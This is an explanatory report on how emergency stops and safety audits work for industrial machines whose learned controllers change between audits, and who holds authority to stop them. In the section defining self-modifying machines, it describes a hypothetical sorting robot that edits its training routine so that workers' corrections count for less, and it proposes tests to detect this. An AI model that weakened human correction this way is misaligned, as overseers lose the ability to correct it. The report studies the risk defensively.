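# Who can stop a machine that changes its own behaviour between audits, and how emergency stops must change

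## How emergency stops and safety audits work today

An emergency stop is a function that a person deliberately triggers to avert danger from a machine, and that stays in force until someone deliberately resets it. Most people know it as a red button on a yellow background. The standards and laws for emergency stops developed around machines with fixed programs. An engineer writes the program, an assessor examines the machine, and the machine then repeats the same movements until someone rebuilds or reprograms it.

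Some machines in factories and warehouses now have controllers that learn from data, retune themselves or receive retrained models after the last safety assessment. A robot arm may therefore move differently in autumn from how it moved when an inspector watched it in spring. This raises the questions of who is able, allowed and required to stop such a machine, and whether the emergency stop button still works as intended. The answers start from the existing scheme, which works well for the machines it was designed for.

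### Four kinds of stop

The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires every machine to have a normal stop control that brings it safely to a complete standstill and takes priority over the start control. Once the machine is still, the normal stop cuts the energy supply to its actuators (the motors and cylinders that move it). An operational stop leaves that energy on, for instance because a machine that pauses between parts would lose time powering up again. The control system must then monitor the standstill and maintain it.

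A protective stop comes from a safeguard, without anyone pressing a button. The usual example is a light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, which halts the machine when a body breaks a beam. Many protective stops also end automatically. Omron, for example, lets the installer of a Techman robot arm choose whether the arm resumes by itself or waits for someone to press play. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a guide that the US workplace-safety agency OSHA wrote for its inspectors, accepts automatic resumption if sensors keep monitoring the space and confirm that nobody is in it. The guide also describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean reflector restored the signal, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker.

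The main standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850, published by the International Organization for Standardization as *Safety of machinery* (2015). It defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action sets off. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot cell to have both a protective stop and an independent emergency stop.

An emergency stop must work at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, though it must not disable functions such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person. It must also latch, which means that the stop holds until someone resets it by hand at the device, and until then no start command has any effect on what it stopped. Releasing the button only permits a restart, which takes a separate action. Mechanical latching and manual reset became explicit requirements with the 2006 edition of the ISO standard,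 and the current edition also calls for instructions to inspect the machine before resetting it.

Each emergency stop button controls a predetermined section of the machinery, called its "span of control", so pressing one may not stop everything. ISO also warns that an emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up, so a mechanic who wants to climb into the machine has to isolate the energy supply and lock it off first.

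The last rule is that an emergency stop, as a "complementary protective measure", may not stand in for guards, light curtains or safer design. Leuze, a maker of safety sensors, explains that it ranks below technical safeguards and changes to the construction itself because a person has to trigger it. Designers are supposed to make the machine safe even if nobody presses the button.

### What happens to the power

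Stops differ in how they bring the machine to rest, as well as in who or what triggers them. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the machine's power.

A Category 0 stop cuts power to the actuators at once. The standard's term for this is an uncontrolled stop, because nothing controls the machine's motion as it comes to rest. On a robot arm with ABB's IRC5 controller, the drive units lose power immediately, according to the manual's chapter *Protective stop and emergency stop*. A Category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes, then cuts it. The same ABB arm brakes with its servo motors, and the controller removes drive power after about one second.

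In a Category 2 stop, the machine brakes to a halt but keeps its power on. OSHA gives the example of a robot that shares its space with workers. It stops when a person steps in, stays still under monitoring, and resumes when the person has left. Keeping the power on lets the machine resume faster and reduces wear on the switches. According to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, the company's robot arms stay on their programmed path while braking this way.

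Only Categories 0 and 1 can be used for an emergency stop. *Stop Category*, from wenglor, rules out Category 2 when there is danger because the drives remain live. A risk assessment determines the choice between the other two. Category 0 does not depend on the control system. Category 1 usually stops a heavy arm sooner and more gently, but for the one second before the timed power cut, people's safety depends on the drives and software still working.

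### One stop, from button to motor

Suppose a worker on a packing line sees a colleague's sleeve catch in a roller and hits the emergency stop button. Safety engineers divide what happens next into detection, evaluation and reaction.

An emergency stop button contains two electrical contacts, each on its own circuit. Both circuits carry current while the machine runs, so a torn wire has the same effect as a pressed button. A safety-rated input module compares the two circuits. Siemens' *SIRIUS Safety Integrated Application Manual* (2014) explains that this comparison matters because a squashed cable can connect the circuits to each other, and a device that does not check for this may then fail to trip when one contact is faulty.

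A fail-safe controller, an industrial computer that continually tests itself, registers the open contacts, applies the safety logic and switches off its outputs. This opens two contactors, heavy electrical switches in the motor's supply line, either of which can cut the power alone. A feedback circuit checks whether both have opened. If one has welded shut, the other still stops the roller, and the feedback circuit blocks the next start until someone repairs the fault.

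The emergency stop does not depend on the program that plans the machine's ordinary movements. When the two contactors open, the motor has no current, whatever that program does.

### Putting a number on the stop

Any part of the chain can fail. Some failures only cost money, such as a loose wire that halts the machine for no reason. A dangerous failure leaves the stop unable to act when someone needs it. Engineers express its likelihood as PFHD, the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. They estimate the PFHD of each part and add up the figures, as Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* sets out. The total must stay below a limit.

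Ding, Cui and colleagues, who work at Siemens, quote the values for a chain of exactly this design in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). The chain is a Siemens reference example with an emergency-stop button, a fail-safe S7-1500 controller and two monitored contactors that carry out a Category 0 stop. ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 are standards with parallel methods for the calculation.

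| Part of the chain | What it contains | PFHD under ISO 13849-1 | PFHD under IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop button with two circuits | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | Processor (2 × 10⁻⁹), input module (1 × 10⁻⁹), output module (2 × 10⁻⁹) | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two monitored contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Whole chain | | about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ | about 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

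A rate of 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour means one dangerous failure in roughly 135 million hours, or about 15,000 years of continuous running. Ten thousand such machines running day and night would have about two failures every three years. A failure of the stop hurts someone only if it coincides with an emergency.

The standards group these failure rates into grades. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels from a to e. In the table in Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, level a allows up to 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, and level e, the strictest, covers 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷. The Siemens chain's rate is slightly below that range, so it also gets level e. IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL), which run from 1 to 3 for machinery, and the chain reaches SIL 3.

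The two methods give estimates for the same pair of contactors that differ by a factor of five, so the third digit in these figures means little. The contactor figure also depends on how often the designer assumed the contactors would switch. Contactors wear out by switching, so engineers derive their failure rate from the number of cycles they survive. Under ISO 13849-1, a contactor that switches twice as often as assumed has half the expected time to a dangerous failure, so a machine that starts tripping its stops more often will wear out its contactors sooner.

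A low number alone is not enough for a high performance level. Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines* say the level also depends on the circuit's architecture, the share of dangerous failures the system detects itself, and its resistance to a single cause disabling both channels. In the Siemens chain, the self-checks detect at least 99% of dangerous failures. The architecture classes, B and 1 to 4, are also called "Categories", but they are unrelated to stop categories. The Siemens contactors have a Category 4 architecture and perform a Category 0 stop.

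PFHD also covers only random component failures. A mistake in the specification or the software is there from the first day and has no rate per hour. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), the German accident insurers' guide to ISO 13849, therefore treats such systematic failures separately from the probability calculation and gives software changes their own section. Systematic failures have to be prevented through disciplined design, testing and documentation.

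### What an audit examines

In this report, an audit is any formal safety assessment that permission to run the machine depends on. A machine normally goes through several audits, and different people carry them out.

Before sale, the manufacturer must show that the machine meets the legal safety requirements, a process the European Union calls conformity assessment. Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. For listed categories with a serious inherent risk, the law prescribes special procedures, which can involve a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state.

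An integrator, the firm that combines the robot arm with its gripper, conveyors and fences, carries out a risk assessment before the machine goes into service. The team lists every task people will perform around the machine, the hazards of each, and the measures against them. OSHA calls for a separate assessment even for two identical robots in the same plant, because they may handle different parts along different paths, and one may stand beside a wall and the other beside a walkway. After the assessment, the integrator performs a site acceptance test, and the deployer, the company that will use the machine, verifies it.

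After that, the deployer has to keep the installation in the state that passed. OSHA recommends periodic tests to confirm that the conditions of use have not changed since installation. The inspector measures how fast the machine stops, tests the sensors and compares the safety settings with the documents. One quick method uses checksums, which are short codes that a computer calculates from the stored safety settings. The code changes if anyone has altered a value. Outside firms often do this work. OSHA sets no fixed interval for the tests and refers to the industry standard instead. It also expects another check whenever something changes, such as after a rebuild, a repair or the introduction of a new task.

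Stopping time shows how tightly an audit ties its verdict to the machine as it was on the day. A light curtain protects people only if it stands far enough away for the machine to stop before a person reaches it. The required distance, in the formula that Ding and colleagues take from the standard ISO 13855, is

S = K × T + C

where K is the speed of approach (1,600 mm per second for a walking person), T is the total time from broken beam to standstill, and C is an allowance for how far a body part can reach through before the curtain detects it. For a curtain that detects objects of 30 mm, C is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm. If the machine stops in 0.3 seconds, the curtain has to stand 480 + 128 = 608 mm away. Let the machine move faster or carry more, so that it needs 0.4 seconds, and the safe distance grows to 768 mm. The curtain is still bolted to the floor at 608.

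### What the scheme takes for granted

All of this assumes that the running machine is still the one that was audited. OSHA calls a robot's movements predictable as long as the workpiece and the environment stay constant. Periodic inspections check for changes, but only in particular places. For example, a checksum of the safety settings will still match if a retrained model moves the arm along new paths without changing those settings. Extending the checksum to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would help. But Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, that a robot can also store records and skills in memory and reuse them later without changing its weights.

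The scheme also assumes that removing power makes the machine safe. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive assumption, and the good figures for the Siemens chain depend on it, since the chain reacts only by opening two switches. Engineers have long known of exceptions. A vertical axis without a brake drops when its supply goes off, as Leuze notes, and ISO allows for magnetic clamps that must stay energised to hold the workpiece. Designers handle these one by one, with a brake or a separate supply, but a walking robot that falls over when it loses power is a harder case.

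Finally, the scheme assumes that the person at the button knows how the machine normally behaves. The 1996 edition of the ISO standard contained a diagram of the emergency stop as a sequence in time, beginning when a person becomes aware that a stop is necessary. Everything the engineers calculate comes after that moment. The detection figure of 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ is for the button and its wiring, and the table has no entry for the worker who has to notice the danger. The current ISO standard requires a design in which nobody has to weigh the consequences before pressing the button. But the worker must still judge whether a movement is wrong or merely unfamiliar, and learned to do that by watching the machine do the same thing every day.

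## What counts as a machine changing its own behaviour between audits

The audited version of a machine is the exact hardware, software, settings and model weights that the last audit examined. A self-modifying machine is one that can come to behave differently from its audited version without anyone rebuilding it, because it learns, tunes itself, writes its own programs or receives a model retrained on its data. The change is usually in the learned controller, the part of the control system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

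People use "learning machine" for several quite different situations, and an inspector who arrives afterwards will find different traces of each.

| What changed | Factory example | Who caused it | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the surroundings (the model is frozen) | A driverless cart moves to a hall with narrower aisles | The deployer | None in the machine: weights and checksums still match |
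| Numerical settings | A robot arm's drive retunes itself as the gearbox wears | The machine, using a routine the manufacturer wrote | Old and new values, if the drive logs them |
| Weights, on one machine | An arm learns an assembly task from a worker's demonstration | The machine and the worker who taught it | New weights, and the demonstration if someone kept it |
| Weights, across the fleet | 1,000 picking robots receive a model retrained on their own data | The manufacturer | A version number, and test results at the manufacturer |
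| The stock of programs | A robot writes a routine for packing a new product and saves it | The machine, at a worker's request | The program text, if someone reads it |
| The way it will learn | A sorting robot edits its training routine so that workers' corrections count for less | The machine | Possibly nothing, unless it logs changes to the routine itself |

The cart's audit no longer applies in the new hall, even though nothing in the cart has changed and it is therefore not a self-modifying machine. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, describe this problem for factory vehicles that brake when a camera sees an obstacle. Corridor widths and driving speeds differ between shop floors, so a vision system that is safe on one floor may not be safe on the next. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, argue that when the surroundings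 have drifted, the machine needs to be reassessed for the new conditions rather than restricted, because the old assessment no longer describes the place where it works.

Self-tuning can make a machine unsafe, even though it looks the most harmless kind of change. If the arm's drive tunes itself for speed and the arm then takes 0.4 seconds to stop instead of 0.3, its light curtain is now 160 mm too close by the formula in the previous section.

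A robot taught by demonstration may not copy the movement it was shown, even if the worker teaching it assumes it will. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) discusses an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum after watching a person do it. The robot reached the same goal with quite different hand movements, because its hand was built differently and it gripped the pendulum differently. An assessor who had approved the person's movement would not have approved the one the robot used.

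Retraining a fleet model leaves the best records. The European Union's machinery law requires a log of each version of safety software uploaded after sale, available for five years. Such a log shows when the software changed and which version is running, but not which movements changed. People can read a program that a robot has written for itself, but someone has to do so before the robot runs it.

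The sorting robot is the strangest case. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, consider systems that can edit what they can represent, how much new evidence changes them, or which edits to themselves they accept. Their simplest example is a learner that receives two signals, task reward and human correction, and gradually reduces the weight on the second while still performing well. If that weight falls from 1 to 0.1, a simple learner of this kind needs ten corrections to change as much as it once did after one. A test of the robot's current behaviour would not reveal this. The evidence so far is a small synthetic study in which visible competence hardly changed while corrections became less effective. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have shown the effect in any deployed system.

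### The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour"

The EU's machinery law applies from 20 January 2027. The European Parliament lists six categories of machinery that the law always requires an outside assessor to check. Two of the six are safety components and embedded systems that perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The law does not define "self-evolving".

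Take a camera system that stops a press when it recognises a hand. The manufacturer trained its neural network once, froze it and shipped it. Does the system need an outside assessor?

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, uses a "capability-based" reading. A machine counts as changing its own behaviour if that behaviour came from an adaptive process and extends to patterns it has never encountered, whether or not its weights change after delivery. Intertek expressly includes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) that stopped before the sale. Since most machine learning in machinery has fixed weights on delivery, this reading covers nearly all of it.

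Launer and Karrasch (2026) take the opposite view in *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung*, a set of slides from the law firm Osborne Clarke. They say a system that has finished its training and no longer develops does not count as changing its own behaviour under the law.

Intertek has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells the kind of assessment its reading would require, and Osborne Clarke advises the machine builders who would have to pay for it. Neither firm offers much argument. Intertek cites no provision of the law, and Osborne Clarke's view is one bullet point, so the legal text itself is worth checking.

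The recitals of the European Union's law, its explanatory opening paragraphs, partly support each side. Recital 55 exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network can no longer learn, which supports the lawyers' view. But software must meet both conditions to be exempt, and nobody programmed the network in the ordinary sense. Recital 54 lists dependence on data and opacity among the reasons for outside assessment, and a frozen network is as opaque as one that is still learning. KAN (2021), the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, had already observed that even fixed learned strategies are hard to assess and check.

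On the other hand, if every trained model counted as self-evolving, the term would add nothing to "machine learning approaches", and the legislators presumably meant it to add something. The law's rule on risk assessment also refers to the "intended evolution" of behaviour during the machine's lifecycle, which would be an odd way to describe training that ended before the sale. The narrow reading seems to fit the law's wording better, though Intertek's reading fits the stated reasons better.

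The European Commission has not settled what counts as a machine changing its own behaviour. It is preparing a guide to the law, and one drafting group is working on safety functions that use AI. In the draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April, officials confirmed that the guide will be "purely supportive and non-binding". According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running news page from a maker of compliance software, the expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, but none covers this question, and the drafters had not yet agreed on the text about AI. The outside assessors have not defined such behaviour either. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) only establish that the assessor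 examines the embedded self-evolving system, not the whole machine, and that a certificate lasts at most five years.

A later law may answer this question. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the EU decided in July 2026 to move its requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the machinery law, and that the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them.

The nightly fleet update is a difficult case for the narrow reading of "self-evolving". Each night's model is frozen, so the robot runs software that cannot learn during the day, yet its behaviour may change thirty times in a month. A lawyer could argue that the manufacturer, not the robot, is making the changes. That may be a correct reading of the term, but it does not reduce the risk to the worker standing next to the robot.

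Both readings also cover only systems that perform a safety function. If a learned controller plans the arm's path, and a conventional light curtain and stop circuit protect people from the arm, the controller falls outside both categories, however much it learns.

### Why planned learning is not a "substantial modification"

The law has a separate rule for machines that someone alters after sale. Whoever makes a "substantial modification" must put the machine through a new conformity assessment. A change counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

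- It happens after the machine has gone on sale or into service, by physical or digital means.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It calls either for added guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Learning does not meet the second condition if the manufacturer planned it. For example, a robot sold as able to learn new grips from experience is doing what the manufacturer planned when it learns one, even if no assessor has seen that grip.

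The exemption exists because the law requires manufacturers to deal with planned changes before sale. Their risk assessment must cover foreseen software updates and any foreseeable hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. The rule on modifications was a response to concerns, described in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), about people who add functions or improve performance without the manufacturer's agreement. Some market surveillance authorities also wanted a new assessment after any safety-relevant software update not foreseen in the manufacturer's original risk assessment.

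The same proposal also lists the concern that manufacturers may be unable to fully assess the risks of machine learning before the product goes on sale. The exemption for planned learning relies on that assessment. If the manufacturer could not foresee what the machine would learn, the assessment is incomplete, but the definition still does not require a new one.

The manufacturer must still design the control system to keep a self-evolving machine within its defined task and movement space, and to prevent the machine from changing its own settings or rules where that could create a hazard, including while it learns. Planned learning that becomes dangerous therefore breaches the design requirements, but it does not trigger a new assessment, so somebody has to notice the breach.

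The arm that now needs 0.4 seconds to stop shows how narrow the definition is. If the manufacturer planned the self-tuning, there is no substantial modification. Even if a technician at the plant had changed the tuning in a way the manufacturer never foresaw, the change might not count as substantial under a literal reading. The risk would have gone up, but the remedy is to move the existing light curtain back by 160 mm, which can be done without adding a curtain or changing the safety control system.

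The law does not specify how detailed a plan must be, and the Commission had published no guidance on substantial modification by mid-November 2026. An assessor can test a plan that states "grip force will vary between 20 and 60 newtons", but not one that states only "the robot will improve with use".

### How many hours a version needs

Some of these difficulties would go away if a manufacturer could simply test each new version. For rare failures the arithmetic is discouraging.

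Suppose the aim is to show that a version has fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is the upper limit for performance level d, the second-strictest grade. Assume that failures occur independently at a constant rate λ. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a tester needs enough failure-free hours that a machine at that rate would have got through them by luck only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives

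T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁶ = 3 million hours

One machine would need to run for about 342 years, or 3 million hours, without a dangerous failure. If one occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. Level e, with its limit of 10⁻⁷, requires 30 million hours even without a failure.

| Failure-free experience with one version | Hours | Rate it rules out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
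| One machine, updated every night | 24 | above 1 failure in 8 hours |
| Fleet of 1,000, updated every night | 24,000 | above 1 failure in 8,000 hours |
| Fleet of 1,000, same version for 125 days | 3,000,000 | above 1 failure in 1,000,000 hours |

The middle row still allows one dangerous failure per 8,000 machine-hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 would average three such failures a day, yet have none on about one day in twenty. With nightly updates, the fleet would need 125,000 machines to collect the required hours between updates. A fleet of 1,000 could collect them if it were updated every four months instead, but the machines would improve more slowly.

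A bigger fleet does not help if the machines learn individually. If a thousand arms each learn from their own workers, they become a thousand versions with 24 hours each. An arm that adjusts its weights after every movement does not stay the same version for even 24 hours.

The calculation also optimistically assumes that someone notices every dangerous failure, even when nobody was in the way. It treats all hours as alike, although a faulty model fails in particular situations. Running a thousand robots overnight in empty aisles, for example, provides very little evidence of how they behave around people.

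Engineers can estimate how often an ordinary stop circuit will fail by adding up the known failure rates of its parts. They can't do this for a set of trained weights, because there is no comparable list of parts with known failure rates.

### When old evidence still counts

Evidence about version 41 of a controller can carry over to version 42 when it concerns something the update did not touch. If a hard-wired circuit cuts the power whenever the arm exceeds a set speed, tests of that circuit stay valid under any learned controller, provided the tests did not depend on what the controller commands. But if the new version trips the circuit more often, the contactors wear faster and the circuit's old failure rate no longer holds.

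Evidence about the controller's own behaviour is harder to keep after retraining, because any of its outputs may have changed. Comparing the old and new weights does not show whether the earlier evidence still applies, since a small numerical change can leave the robot's behaviour the same in almost every situation and make it much worse in one. Past operating hours are also weak evidence once the robot's surroundings have changed.

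Suppose engineers can show that version 42 behaves exactly like version 41 except in situations that make up 0.1% of operating time, so the old evidence still covers the other 99.9%. To keep dangerous failures in the changed situations below 10⁻⁶ per hour of total operation, the robot must have fewer than one per 1,000 hours spent in those situations. Showing that takes 3,000 failure-free hours in them, a thousandth of the original requirement, but collecting those hours in normal operation would take 3 million hours. The old evidence saves time only if the engineers know which situations changed and can stage them on a test floor or in a simulator good enough to trust.

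### Proposals for keeping an assessment current

Just-in-time certification moves part of the assessment to the moment when the machine acts. Eder and colleagues explain that a conventional assessor has to consider every behaviour a system might adopt, and a learning machine might adopt a huge number. A runtime monitor, which watches the machine as it runs and intervenes when it is about to cross a limit, has to check only the machine's current behaviour. Engineers write the safety requirements as a formal model and derive the monitor from it. The monitor can stay the same while the controller changes, so it can collect evidence over years.

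Someone still has to know the requirements in advance. For robots that share a workspace with people, the risk assessment of each task supplies values such as the maximum speed and the minimum distance from a person. If nobody had thought of sharp workpieces, a monitor with those values would let an arm do a newly taught task at an approved speed while holding a freshly cut sheet of metal at face height. Eder and colleagues conclude that each newly learned task needs its own assurance, and so does the learning process, since a robot that learns by trial and error has to try some bad actions. DGUV Test's *Allgemeine Grundsätze für die sicherheitstechnische Bewertung von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI)* (2021), guidance from the German accident insurers' testing service, says that a machine that keeps learning needs continuous verification, which it calls very difficult. It also says that such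 learning should have no dangerous influence on safety functions.

Cheng and colleagues have the more modest aim of finding out what a change has invalidated. They start from a safety case, a tree-shaped argument that begins with the claim "this machine is safe" and branches down to pieces of evidence. They attach searchable tags to each piece and, where possible, write it as a formula that software can evaluate.

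In one of their examples, the camera on a factory vehicle detects an object that is not there, and the vehicle makes a nuisance stop, meaning a stop when there is no danger. The safety case treats this as merely inconvenient, on the assumption that any vehicle behind keeps at least its own braking distance. If the plant then buys faster tow trucks, which travel at 1.4 metres per second instead of 1.0, their braking distance nearly doubles, because it grows with the square of speed. Nobody has changed the camera or its model, but a search for "rear agent" and "braking distance" finds the assumption that has failed.

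After that, the engineers may find that all the evidence still holds and only update the stored values. Otherwise, they may have to collect more data until a failed item holds again, or rebuild the argument with human help. The method works well for changed surroundings and settings, but less well for retraining, because new weights put every test result about the model in doubt at once. It also finds only dependencies that somebody wrote down, and Cheng and colleagues concede that gaps in the argument may require repeating tests. They built a prototype but did not report measurements of how many invalid items it catches.

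Another approach is to get changes approved before they happen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through "predetermined change control plans". The manufacturer describes the planned changes, the procedure for developing and testing them, and their expected risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer may make those changes without a new application. *Marktzugang von kontinuierlich-lernenden KI-Systemen in der Medizin*, from the German electrotechnical association VDE, proposes the same instrument for European medical devices. It also notes that the medical AI systems reaching the market had generally been static, so there is little experience with devices that keep learning.

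A plan for a factory robot might allow retraining to set grip force anywhere between 20 and 60 newtons, as long as stopping time stays under 0.3 seconds and the new model passes a fixed set of tests. Such a plan would be clearly better than a manufacturer's general statement that the robot will learn. EU machinery law already treats changes the manufacturer foresaw as part of the original assessment, but for most machines no outsider reviews those changes, whereas the FDA does for the products it regulates.

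Under the plan, an overnight test can check a stopping time, but it still cannot show a failure rate of 10⁻⁶. The approved limits must therefore be tight enough to keep people safe even when the model operating within them is bad. Plans also work poorly for robots that write their own programs, because nobody can list the programs beforehand. A robot that edits its own training routine changes the procedure the regulator approved.

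Eide and Holt's ARC-2 would assess only the difference between the machine as it is now and the machine as certified. They define a certified region B, which includes the conditions under which the tests took place, and measure the distance from it to the machine's current state S(t):

Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

The distance is zero as long as the machine stays inside the region. Once the distance exceeds a tolerance, the response depends on what has drifted. If the model, its tested abilities or its performance at work has drifted, the machine loses permissions or is re-examined. If the surroundings have drifted, the certificate must be renewed. For machines that keep learning, and whose stored version therefore keeps changing, Eide and Holt measure the distance from a pre-approved range of changes, citing the FDA's plans as the model. They let a drop in performance reduce a robot's permissions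 automatically, but only people can extend them, because a robot that scores better than it did at certification may have drifted towards easier work.

This proposal organises the problem more completely than the others, but it is the least tested. Eide and Holt admit that nobody can observe Δ as a single number. In practice it is a collection of indirect measurements, and they have not specified how to combine these or where to set the thresholds. They have no data from real or simulated machines on how often the method would miss a dangerous change or raise a false alarm.

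A more basic difficulty is that a short distance from the certified state can still carry a large risk. A model that behaves as before in 99.9% of situations will look close to that state on almost any average. Eide and Holt partly allow for this by judging a machine on its worst confirmed result, but that works only if someone has observed the result. The sorting robot that has stopped responding to its workers' corrections might show no distance at all. For that case, Wang and colleagues suggest testing how the machine learns as well as how it behaves, for instance by giving it a batch of corrections and measuring how much it changes. If a fault that took four corrections to fix in spring takes forty in autumn, an auditor has a reason to withdraw approval, even if the robot passes every test of how it moves.

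## What stop authority consists of

Stop authority is the ability, permission and duty to halt a machine, together with the information needed to act on them. An auditor who finds that a machine's behaviour has drifted can withdraw approval, but the next audit may be a year away, so someone else must have stop authority until then.

- Ability is a working control within reach that stops the machine in question, and not just the conveyor beside it.
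- Permission means that the holder can use the control without penalty, even if the stop later proves needless.
- Duty is an obligation to stop the machine under certain conditions.
- Information is what the holder needs to judge whether those conditions exist: how the machine normally moves, what has changed, and which limits it has to respect.

A person can have any of these without the rest. A temporary worker on a packing line may have the ability to stop it, because she stands a metre from the red button, but not the permission, because she knows that the last temp who pressed it was not offered another shift. An engineer at the robot's manufacturer may see the motor currents and software version of every arm in the fleet, but not whether someone is standing beside one. A plant manager may be responsible for safe operation around the clock, but at three in the morning he is at home,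 with no control within reach except his phone.

### Giving the authority to everyone

Many companies let any worker stop the work. The best-known example is Toyota's andon cord, which runs along the assembly line. A worker who notices a problem pulls the cord, a lamp shows which station needs help, and a team leader walks over. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that station, and stops there unless the leader has cleared the call. If a car spends 60 seconds at a station and the worker pulls the cord after 20, the two of them have 40 seconds to fix the problem before the line stops.

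The andon cord is mainly a way for a worker to ask for help. It is within reach, pulling it is a normal part of the job, and the team leader who responds brings a second opinion. The worker also knows what a correctly fitted part looks like, having fitted thousands. A machine that changes its movements takes away some of that knowledge. It may also leave no time to consult the leader. A loose bolt can wait 40 seconds, but an arm swinging towards someone's head has to be stopped immediately, so a dangerous machine still needs an emergency stop.

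The oil and gas industry has a similar policy called stop-work authority, under which any worker may halt a job that seems unsafe. Its best-documented failure occurred on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that Transocean operated for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, gas from the Macondo well reached the rig and exploded, killing eleven people.

BP, Transocean and the contractor Halliburton all had stop-work policies, according to the investigation report by BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator. Transocean gave each employee an "obligation to interrupt an operation" to prevent an incident. Every witness who testified knew about the authority. Nobody used it on the day of the blowout, despite numerous anomalies, and the investigators listed this as a contributing cause.

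On paper, the crew had permission and a duty to stop work, but they seem to have lacked information. The investigators found no evidence that crew members were aware of the multiple anomalies. An audit in March 2010 had found that most of the crew felt comfortable identifying hazards. Their supervisors were less confident in them, and the auditors wrote of the crew that "they don't know what they don't know".

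However, the evidence about what the crew noticed has a large gap. Hopkins, who studied the monitoring of the well, points out that the Transocean employees responsible for watching the instruments all died. They may have missed the warning signs, or seen them and explained them away.

Several gas alarms went off on the bridge, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011). The bridge crew could have shut down the engines, which can ignite gas, but they left them running. Nobody had trained them or given them a procedure for deciding when to shut the engines down. The Coast Guard thinks an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms.

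The rig also had two commanders. The offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to the well, and the captain was in charge between locations or in an emergency. Professional Mariner reports, from the investigators' findings, that command did not pass to the captain at once when the explosions began. He was unsure of his authority and asked the manager for permission to disconnect the rig from the well. By then the crew could no longer disconnect it. The subsea supervisor had already tried, and although his control panel appeared to show the system working properly, he concluded that the signal had never left the panel.

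### Fear, blame and deadlines

Two years later, welding on a Gulf platform operated by Black Elk Energy ignited vapour in a pipe connected to an oil tank, and three workers died after the explosion. BSEE (2013) found no evidence that anyone had used stop-work authority, and several workers said they constantly worried about losing their jobs if they raised safety concerns. A consultant had also wrongly told them that the pipes were purged and the platform was safe. It is hard to say whether the fear or the false information mattered more. Workers who believed the pipes were empty would have had no reason to stop the welding, even if their jobs had been secure.

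Requiring workers to use stop authority may not help. US offshore rules introduced in 2013 both authorise and require workers to stop work that poses an imminent danger. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board objects in its *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) that managers may criticise workers for stopping a safe job, while investigators may fault them for not stopping a dangerous one. Some workers might respond by trying not to notice danger. The Board prefers the British and Norwegian approach, which gives elected safety representatives powers without a duty to use them.

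The Board also thinks "imminent danger" is too narrow a test. Offshore safety depends on several barriers, so the loss of one critical barrier should be enough to stop work even if the others still function. The same reasoning applies to a robot whose safety assessment no longer matches its behaviour. The light curtain and fence may still be there, but nobody has confirmed that they are in the right place for the new movements.

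### How often people stop work

Ragain, Ragain and colleagues (2011), in *Study*, report that employees intervene in only two in five of the unsafe acts they see. EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* reports that about a fifth of respondents to the same survey stay silent because they think speaking up would make no difference. They have some reason to think so, since 20.7% of interventions fail to stop the unsafe act. Together, these figures imply that interventions stop about 32% of the unsafe acts employees see (0.4 × 0.793).

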